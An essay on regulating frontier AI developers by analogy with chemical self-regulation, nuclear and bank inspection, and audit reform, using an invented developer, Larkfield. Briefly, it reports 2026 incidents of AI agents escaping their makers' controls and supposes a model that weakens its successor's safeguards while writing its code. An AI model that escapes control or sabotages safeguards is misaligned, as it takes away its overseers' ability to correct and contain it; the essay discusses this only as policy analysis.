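Free-riding is a worse problem among AI developers than among polluters. One factory can make up for another's emissions by cutting its own twice as far, but if Larkfield tests its models twice as carefully, a rival's model can still help someone make a pathogen. A voluntary AI scheme with one free-rider may therefore fail in its purpose even if every other developer complies.

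Xepapadeas (2004) distinguishes firms that never join from firms that join and then don't comply. The second group is harder to spot, and the best-known study of them is of the chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

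The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices. These specified the kinds of effort a company should make but set no pollution targets. The code on pollution, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and a company could arguably satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

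*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. The test was possible because American law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and between 130 and 160 of those companies were members of the programme at any one time.

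They weighted each chemical by how little of it a plant could spill before it had to report an emergency. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for the alcohol in rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that. (To measure how well known each company was, they asked business students whether they recognised its name.)

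Large, well-known companies joined more often, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to protect, and so did companies that polluted more than was normal for their type of business. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox ran a stricter test that looked only at changes within each company, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

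Their models also explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others, and emissions are not a measure of accidents or worker safety. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The industry as a whole also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its improvement sped up after 1990, but among companies that had not joined the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to these companies. If they are right, it helped the environment unintentionally, while shielding its own members from scrutiny.

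The association eventually tightened the rules. In 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported the industry's reply to the research, that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report had credited the study with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He added that self-regulation works when a government or pressure group can discipline members, and that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

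### The nuclear power institute

The usual counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also a private body that sets standards for its own members. The American nuclear industry founded it after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In a detailed study, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

King and Lenox used Rees's work to ask why the nuclear power institute did better than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. The institute assessed its members itself, and twice it chose to pass an assessment to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation limited how much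 they competed with each other. The institute had all these advantages at once, so it is hard to say how much each of them mattered.

Only a few companies train frontier AI models, but competition among them is not muted, and their voluntary safety schemes have no equivalent of the institute's assessments. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance, but each company applies its own framework and decides which outsiders to let in. This arrangement is much closer to early Responsible Care.

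AI developers in the United States already face a government threat of sorts. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. But in Anthropic's case the government used export controls, which are normally used to decide who may receive a technology. In the nuclear industry, the institute's judgements carried weight because the nuclear commission could send its own inspectors into a plant after a bad report. A developer that fears an export order has a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but not necessarily to test its models properly.

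### Disasters and defectors

A disaster makes a law more likely for everyone in the industry at once, but a law doesn't always come next. American chemical companies wrote a code after Bhopal, and nuclear companies built an institute after Three Mile Island, whereas a statute followed within weeks of Armagh. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that they appeared only in industries that the public and the government saw as untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe. When q jumps, companies become willing to accept a higher V, and the quickest way to show it is to announce a programme.

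AI has not had an accident on that scale. In 2026, developers disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their makers' controls, but Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The incidents did intensify the argument about where the limits should be.

A company can come to support a law when a competitor abandons the voluntary scheme, even if there has been no accident. Suppose Larkfield spends £15 million a year on a voluntary scheme, and a rival that spends nothing releases its models sooner and takes £40 million a year of Larkfield's business. The scheme now costs Larkfield £55 million. A law that bound both companies would cost Larkfield £50 million in total and remove the rival's head start. Larkfield used to oppose such a law but now has a reason to support it, as the larger Victorian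 mill owners did with factory inspection. If Malhotra and colleagues are right that voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation only when nearly everyone has joined, the rival's defection also revives political support for a law.

In June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety information voluntarily, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He added that a law might become necessary because the companies' incentive to publish could change as models grew more powerful.

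### Developers who ask for a law

By the summer of 2026, all three of those companies had moved from making voluntary commitments to proposing legislation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a standards body. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June that proposed evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and a "procurement gate" for government purchasing. The blueprint would also write into federal law what California, New York and Illinois had passed or were about to pass.

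The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties in OpenAI's blueprint form a sequence, though they look like a list, and that the audits and the procurement gate depend on earlier steps OpenAI does not spell out. Endorsing audits places little burden on a company until someone can carry them out.

Anthropic went furthest towards a statute. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, called for compulsory testing, outside evaluators and regular disclosure. In October the company confirmed that it was showing a draft bill to members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the framework's rules would cover only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research.

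Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and review each company periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

The power to stop a model is much narrower. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could make that request. The bill would override some state laws on the same matters.

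The generous reading is that Anthropic wants its rivals bound by rules it mostly follows already, and wants one national rule instead of a different one in each state. There is decent evidence for this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company's framework goes beyond the laws of California and New York by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators, and a company that only wanted to limit its own obligations would be unlikely to volunteer for those. Anthropic also had recent experience of having no clear rule. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, export restrictions had cut off access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July, and any company would prefer a judge and a written test to that.

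On the hostile reading, Anthropic expects a law anyway and wants to write a mild one. The model shows why this would be rational. If Larkfield thinks a law that would cost it £50 million has a 90 per cent chance of passing, its expected loss is £45 million. It could try to lower that chance, but if it can get Congress to pass a law that costs it £20 million instead, it cuts its expected loss by £25 million, even though the milder law is certain to pass. A company can therefore campaign sincerely for regulation that also reduces its own expected costs.

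The draft offers some evidence for this reading, since the threshold for stopping a model is high and only one department could ask for a stop. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other frontier labs had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

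CNA also compares the override of state laws with Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are compatible only if the draft counts as a strong law, which the critics dispute.

Critics who take the hostile reading often add that big developers want rules too expensive for smaller competitors. That charge looks weak here because the revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies altogether, and a firm trying to shut out start-ups would not normally want them exempted. It still has some force, since a company just above the thresholds would have much the same fixed compliance costs as a far larger one.

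Under both readings, a developer would ask for a law, so the request is weak evidence of its motives. How the developer responds to a bill stricter than its own is a better test. What legislatures will pass also matters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If that pattern holds in Congress, the contents of the first federal statute will largely depend on the companies' voluntary standards, whatever the companies intended.

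### The case for waiting

Some people would rather pass no law until the risks are better understood. They can cite Baker Botts, which notes that the incidents disclosed so far include no billion-dollar damage and no widespread deaths. They can also borrow John Brunner's objection to the railway bill, that officials who write a technical method into law may choose the wrong one. The economics partly supports them. Segerson points out that a rule that prescribes methods as well as results can make firms spend more than necessary to meet a standard. AI tests also go out of date much faster than railway brakes did.

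I find this persuasive against a statute that sets, say, exactly how many volunteers a biology trial needs, but much less persuasive against having any statute at all. A legislature that announces it will wait also tells the companies that q is low, and they will cut what they offer voluntarily, as Larkfield did when its £20 million limit fell to £5 million. The public could then have weaker protection while the legislature waits for better evidence.

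Better evidence does not emerge on its own either. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care members were improving no faster than outsiders only because a law made every sizeable plant report its emissions in the same form, whether or not it had joined. They say such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report on their models' risks, but each company still chooses most of its own tests, so an outsider repeating the chemical study on AI developers would have very little to compare.

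## How a standing inspectorate works: powers, codes and sanctions

King and Lenox could compare chemical plants because American law made the plants report their emissions. Officials in a standing inspectorate can also check whether a company's reports are true, and act if they are not. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, posts inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Bank examiners there spend most of their time on banks' private internal reports, and have wide discretion over how to respond.

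### Inspectors with an office at the plant

American nuclear inspectors used to travel to reactors from five regional offices. According to *Is It Working*, an early account of the change, they spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing and evaluating inspections. In June 1974 their agency began a trial that based two inspectors within reach of four reactor sites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, twenty resident inspectors started work in 1978, and the programme grew faster after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. By 1981 every operating plant had residents. Officials had developed the measure before the accident that led to its wider use, as had also happened with railway brakes.

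Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC put the total at about 150 in late 2022, including those at fuel factories and construction sites. On a typical day, a resident might read the operators' logbook in the control room, watch a repair, ask workers whether anything worries them, and check that a fault the company recorded as fixed has been fixed. Residents sometimes turn up at night or at weekends.

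The regulation on access, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the company to give the inspectors a rent-free office, heated and cleaned, where nobody can see them or overhear their conversations. The suggested size for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet. Once inspectors have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules, they get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees have. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. In an NRC article that Kearney (2017) reposted, the agency says it has cited plants where workers gave such warnings.

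These details matter because a company can obstruct an inspection without refusing entry. It can tidy up while inspectors wait an hour at the gate, and a worker is unlikely to mention a faulty valve where his manager can hear him.

Inspectors who work beside the same people for years can succumb to *capture*, which means they start serving the industry they oversee instead of the public, even without bribes. Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from socialising with its workers and lets them stay no longer than seven years. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), former NRC chair Allison MacFarlane cites Japan's Fukushima plant as a warning. Years of collusion between the government and the operator there included "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems.

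A right of entry also achieves little unless inspectors use it. When the current programme began in 2000, it called for about 2,165 hours of routine inspection per site each year, according to an NRC commissioner. Since 2018 the average has been a little over 1,900 hours, roughly one person's working year. In March 2026 the Commission voted for changes that, with some earlier and planned ones, cut those hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that plants have become safer and that some inspections rarely found anything.

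This cut required no change to the regulation on access. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), adds that NRC staff can now make further changes without a vote, unless a majority of commissioners objects, and that the notes announcing these changes are not always public. In September, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked what would make the agency restore a requirement it had dropped. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), set a 15-day deadline for the answer.

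Mock attacks on the plants are an exception, because Congress requires them by statute at least once every three years. The Commission therefore kept the exercises but changed who runs them. The NRC now provides the mock attackers, but after the current round the company will conduct the exercise while NRC inspectors watch. A legislature that wants regular inspections of AI developers would do well to specify in the statute both how often inspections must happen and what they must involve.

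### What bank examiners can see

Bank supervisors work mostly by reading, because a bank can be in serious trouble while its offices look normal. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on what AI regulators could borrow from finance, describes how this works at the largest American banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight biggest bank holding companies. The banks sent some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly.

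The teams also meet staff at every level, from the board down to specialists in one line of business. One question they ask is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A banker can't answer by citing a rule, so he has to explain his reasoning. A supervisor who has followed the bank for years can tell when the explanation is weak.

Supervisors generally look first at how a bank manages risk and leave the individual risks to the bank. They go through the underlying data when a question is especially important or when they suspect the bank has misled them. This approach saves a great deal of labour, but supervisors must rely on the bank to select and summarise most of what they read. Finance workers may not discuss business on personal messaging accounts, so that supervisors can read the messages later, but they can still talk privately in person. In response to these limits, the essay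 argues that a bank caught hiding something can expect a much more intrusive investigation, and that officials with weaker powers would find out even less.

Bank supervisors can act on what they learn without waiting for a bank to break a rule. They do much of this in secret, because banks share sensitive information more readily if it stays confidential. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a supervisor is being patient or too lenient.

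The essay distinguishes two routes to capture. Supervisors may go easy on a bank because they hope to work there, or because they have absorbed the outlook of the bankers they talk to every day. It quotes remedies from Wills, which include moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job with a firm they oversaw. Rotation works against the main reason for a dedicated team, which is that each bank takes so long to understand. The NRC's seven-year limit and Wills's five-year limit both look like guesses at how to balance independence with expertise.

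Another remedy is to examine one issue across several firms at once, which also helps supervisors notice dangers that arise between firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that supervisors had looked so closely at individual banks that they missed these dangers. Comparisons across banks became more common, as did *stress tests*, which estimate how a bank would cope if other institutions got into trouble.

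### From a finding to an order

When a resident inspector finds a significant safety problem, she tells the plant's operators and her own managers. If the problem is more than minor, it goes into a report, and the NRC grades it by colour from green, for very low significance, through white and yellow to red. The NRC inspects a plant more when its problems receive worse grades.

Two inspectors can easily disagree about what is minor. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC added numerical thresholds and set questions to this first decision in June 2026 to make it more consistent. That partly answers the objection that inspectors use their discretion arbitrarily. But the agency expects the new screening to leave fewer low-level findings on record, and an experienced inspector might worry about a run of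 small lapses that each fall below the threshold.

The Commission also changed how it treats white findings, which are of low to moderate significance. If a company discovers the problem itself, the finding no longer counts towards closer oversight, although inspectors still follow it up. The aim is to remove companies' incentive to avoid looking for problems.

The NRC's *Program Overview* lists three main sanctions. A notice of violation identifies the broken requirement and normally requires a written reply. A civil penalty is a fine. An order can change, suspend or revoke the plant's licence. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Authority and Regulations*, the Atomic Energy Act caps fines at $100,000 per violation per day, adjusted upward for inflation. A developer with billions in revenue could treat a fine of that size as a running cost, but not a suspended licence.

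An older NRC guide gives a company 30 days to pay a fine or contest it. If the agency still imposes the fine, the company can request a hearing. The NRC's enforcement policy is not a regulation, so the Commission may depart from it in individual cases. Companies that fix their faults promptly will probably welcome this flexibility, but a company penalised more harshly than its peers will call it arbitrary.

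Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gives more power to the individual inspector. She can issue an *improvement notice*, which sets a deadline for fixing a breach, or a *prohibition notice*, which stops an activity that she believes carries a risk of serious injury. The firm can appeal either notice to a tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force.

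That distinction would work well for regulating AI developers. If Larkfield, the invented developer, appeals against an order to keep better records, waiting for the result does little harm. But if it appeals against an order to hold back a model, and the appeal suspends the order, it can publish the model for anyone to download before the hearing, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would need a judge's agreement before any stop took effect, which protects the company from a bad order but leaves the public exposed while the judge considers it. A short emergency order with a hearing within days would divide the risk between them more evenly.

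### How a code gets its legal force

The British Act of 1974 imposes very general duties. For example, an employer must protect its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The safety regulator can then approve codes of practice for particular kinds of work.

Breaking an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors charge a firm with failing in its duty and prove that it did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the failure as proved unless the firm shows that it met the duty in some other way. For example, a code may call for a type of hoist to be examined every six months, and a factory may instead fit sensors that monitor the hoist all day. If the hoist falls on someone and the factory is prosecuted, it has to convince the court that the sensors were as effective as the examinations.

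American states gave legal force to the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers more directly. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts and then other states wrote boiler rules, and manufacturers had to meet different rules in each state. The society, a private professional body, drew up a common code, whose first edition was dated 1914. States then *incorporated it by reference*, meaning that a law or regulation names the code and so makes its requirements binding without reprinting them. The owner of a boiler that does not meet the code breaks the law even if the boiler is safe, unless the state grants an exemption.

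Incorporating a standard into law gives legislators technical rules they could not have written themselves. It also gives part of the lawmaking to an unelected committee that usually includes people from the industry. A law that adopts one particular edition slowly goes out of date, but if it adopts whatever edition is the latest, the committee can change the law without a vote of the legislature, and American courts have often objected to that.

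The NRC uses the same society's code for reactors, though an operator can use a different method if it first persuades the NRC that the alternative is good enough. As in Britain, the burden of proof is on the company, but it has to make its case before doing the work rather than after an accident.

The British arrangement looks better for most AI testing, because methods change too quickly for a fixed edition and the developer, who knows most about its own test, has to justify departing from the standard one. The European Union's code for AI models works in a broadly similar way. But a defence in court comes too late if the failed method releases something that kills thousands of people. For the few steps that could lead to this, the NRC's version is safer because the company has to ask for approval first.

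### When the owner refuses

In 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; its turn for inspection had come up. The owner refused to let the inspector into the working area without a search warrant, although the statute allowed inspections without one.

The Supreme Court sided with Barlow in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), by five votes to three. It held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes. But it made the required warrant easy to get. The agency does not need evidence that the firm has done something wrong. It can instead show a judge that it chose the firm under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria. It can get the warrant without telling the firm, so a visit can still be a surprise.

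The warrant requirement has an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can hardly expect much privacy from the government. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a car-dismantling yard, the government must have a substantial interest, inspection without a warrant must be necessary to serve it, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to make up for the missing warrant. The Supreme Court kept the exception narrow in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), where it refused to add hotels and counted only four industries it had ever accepted: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car dismantling.

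A new AI inspectorate should probably not count on AI development becoming the fifth industry that the Supreme Court treats as closely regulated, and so open to inspection without a warrant. The Court's early cases gave weight to a long history of close regulation, which AI development lacks. But the Court also observed in *Patel* that running a hotel poses no clear and significant danger to public welfare, and a government lawyer could argue that a model that helps people make pathogens does. It would be prudent to draft the statute to work either way, by requiring warrants for routine visits and letting a company contest a demand for records before it faces a penalty.

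Having to get a warrant would not slow AI inspectors down much, as long as the law also forbids companies to delete records while inspectors wait for it. Alternatively, AI developers could be licensed on the condition that they permit inspection of their records and premises, as holders of reactor licences must, though they might challenge that condition in court.

### Inspecting the firm

Before officials can enter a company's premises, the statute has to define which companies it covers. Several bills have done this based on the companies' models, usually by how much computation was used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the law should instead use characteristics of the company itself.

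They use California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, to show what goes wrong. It would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations to train. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which performed better largely because, once trained, it used more computation on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Deciding which computation to count is also hard. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, or one model may generate the data that trains another, and lawyers could argue at length about whether to include that computation.

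They think a trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities. The NRC was trying to remove a similar incentive when it changed its treatment of white findings.

Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on the relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold excludes small firms. Spending is also easier to check than computation, and the list of companies changes more slowly than the list of models.

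Regulating the firm also covers dangers that no single model contains. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might own two models, a capable one that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker one that has it. Each could pass its own tests even though the two might be dangerous together. An inspector with powers only over individual models might never ask about the combination.

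A developer could try to split its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous models become cheap enough for hundreds of smaller firms to build. They also take no position on how intrusive the rules should be, which they say could range from simple disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants.

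In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sets three conditions for supervision and thinks frontier AI meets them: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The small number of companies helps his case, since a team for each developer is affordable with, say, six developers but not with six hundred. The third condition is the most doubtful, and depends on what inspectors could learn once inside.

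### An inspector at Larkfield

The United States briefly had the beginnings of a reporting system. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. Later that year, a presidential order required developers of powerful models to report on their training, who held the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the weights were protected, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the order relied on a power to gather information under the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

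Suppose Larkfield now has to file similar reports, and an inspector comes to check them. She can start by comparing the training runs Larkfield declared with its bills for computing power. A large bill that matches no declared run needs explaining.

An inspector would want to repeat any tests with surprising results. To do so, she would need access to a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a good deal of information about them. The essay on continuous supervision extends this access to the model's written reasoning, logs of its output and occasionally the training data. According to the essay, supervisors would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

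Incident logs contain only what somebody chose to enter, so the inspector can pick a few alarms from Larkfield's monitoring system and check whether each one reached the log and what happened next. For security, she can check who is able to copy the weights. A tougher test, based on the NRC's mock attacks, could have a hired team try to steal the weights.

Internal use is harder to inspect. Developers use new models in their own research before releasing them, and the essay argues that the most serious future risks are likely to arise there. For instance, a model that writes code for its successor could weaken the successor's safeguards. Safety testing tends to cluster around public releases, so an inspector who comes only when Larkfield announces a model could miss months of internal use. She would need to know which models have access to which systems and hear about changes as they happen.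 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes quarterly confidential reports on how far developers have automated their research. Some federal proposals would go further and place outside evaluators inside the companies.

An inspector who sees all this becomes a target for spies. If her office keeps copies of Larkfield's weights, they could be stolen from there as well as from the company. The essay suggests that supervisors examine weights only at the company's offices and take no copies away. That removes the worst danger, but her notes would still describe the company's weaknesses and need protection too.

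An AI inspectorate would also need to recruit and keep expert inspectors. The NRC puts its prospective resident inspectors through long training and an examination by a board of at least three people, and it still struggles to keep its experts. At a Senate hearing on the agency's 2027 budget, a commissioner said that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports. He complained that interns and fellows would replace the most experienced people. An AI inspectorate would compete for staff with the companies it inspects, which pay far more. Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract good people anyway. They might attract enough for half a dozen small teams, but banning inspectors from joining a developer for several years after they leave, which is the best protection against capture,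 would put some of them off.

The inspectorate's job could also grow. Once officials have access to Larkfield's records, other people will want them to investigate privacy, discrimination and other issues in the news. Wills would limit the inspectorate to the most serious risks. The essay agrees, but says those other complaints must be handled elsewhere and concedes that this would be hard to arrange.

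All these problems are familiar from banks and reactors, and other regulators have at least partial remedies for them. The hardest part of inspecting Larkfield is turning what the inspector sees into a finding. Nuclear engineers have agreed to measure danger by the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, and they can work out roughly how much a broken pump adds to it. AI researchers have no comparable measure. If Larkfield's model helps volunteers plan a dangerous procedure a little faster, nobody can yet say with much confidence how many more deaths to expect as a result, and Larkfield's lawyers will raise that uncertainty at the appeal.

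An inspector can be far surer that Larkfield skipped a test it had promised to run, left an incident out of its log or gave a model access that the company's own rules forbid than that a model is dangerous. Early findings would therefore mostly concern whether the company followed its own procedures, much as bank supervisors start with how a bank manages risk. A judge could easily uphold these findings. But they would not catch a developer that follows every procedure and still builds something dangerous. To stop that developer, an official would have to issue an order based on evidence that experts dispute.

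## Whether inspection improves safety, and who should pay the inspector

Catching a skipped test or an incomplete log helps the public only if the company then behaves differently. That effect is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces where something has already gone wrong. Inspection looks harmful if these workplaces are compared with others, which have fewer injuries, and helpful if injuries are compared before and after a visit, because they usually fall after a bad year anyway. Choosing workplaces to inspect at random avoids both errors.

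### Workplaces picked at random

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen businesses in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these businesses with 409 others, each from the same industry and part of the state and matched as closely as possible on number of employees.

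The inspected businesses went on to have 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26 per cent. Both figures are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 2 to 18 per cent for injuries and 8 to 51 per cent for costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

The study also found no harm to the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had disappeared, against 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The plausible range for the effect on employment ran from a 0.5 per cent fall to a 5.8 per cent rise, so large job losses are unlikely. The range for sales was much wider, from an 8.4 per cent fall to an 8.8 per cent rise, so the effect on sales remains unclear.

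The researchers counted insurance claims because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file one. They didn't use the injury logs that American employers have to keep, because inspectors often make a company keep better records. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Levine (2012) gave the example of very large manufacturing plants, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

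The study was not a true experiment. A U.S. Department of Labor review rated its evidence "moderate" because the researchers never had the full list from which the agency chose businesses to inspect. They built their own comparison group, which may have included businesses that were on the list but were not inspected. The two groups did have similar injury trends before the inspections.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme where they could identify both the workplaces selected for inspection by lottery and those not selected. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, an inspection cut serious injuries by about 4 per cent over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson,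 Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper, puts the fall at 9 per cent over five years. The figures probably differ in part because 24 per cent of the workplaces not selected were inspected later anyway, which the lower figure does not correct for.

Even by the lower figure, an inspection that cost the agency about $3,400 prevented 0.8 serious injuries. Most estimates value preventing a work injury at $15,000 to $50,000, according to Medical Xpress (2012), so inspection seems worthwhile unless employers' costs were very high.

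The effect of an inspection may also depend on what the inspector cites. California requires employers to have an injury prevention programme, with a written document, staff training and hazard surveys. John Mendeloff, who studied the rule for the research organisation RAND, told Insurance Journal (2012) that companies improved after citations for specific failings, such as not training workers, but not after citations for the general failure to have a written programme, which carried a fine of $150. Injuries fell by about 20 per cent after the specific citations, though some of that could be the usual recovery from a bad year. RAND found no evidence that the state's workplace death rate fell after the rule came in.

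An AI developer's safety framework is also a written programme. If Mendeloff's finding carries over, an inspectorate that checks only whether Larkfield, the invented developer, has published a framework will probably do little to improve safety.

Levine also warned the subcommittee against judging voluntary schemes by their members' records. The federal agency runs a voluntary scheme whose members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but firms must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay. He imagined 100 average firms adopting safety methods that have no effect. Injuries would fall at some of them by chance, only those firms could join, and the scheme would appear to work. Members of an AI pledge that expelled any developer with a serious incident would likewise have a good record, whether or not the pledge made them safer.

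### Gujarat's auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, one of India's most industrialised states, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's water and air pollution. The scheme had safeguards on paper, such as allowing the regulator to strike off dishonest auditors and barring audit firms from keeping the same client for more than three years in a row.

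Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 plants, 233 got the new system and 240 kept the old one, according to the research centre J-PAL.

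| Part of the system | Old system | New system | What the change makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant's own choice | Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Payment | A negotiated fee from the plant | A fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool | Making the fee depend on the result |
| Back-checks | None | Fresh measurements by independent engineers for a random 20 per cent of readings | Inventing readings |
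| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees | Careless or slanted measurement |

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged these differences for water and for air, and then averaged the two:

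score = (water average + air average) / 2

An auditor whose readings match perfectly scores zero. One whose readings are 0.4 standard deviations too low for water and 0.2 too low for air scores −0.3. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by about that much. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. One weakness of the formula is that errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score well.

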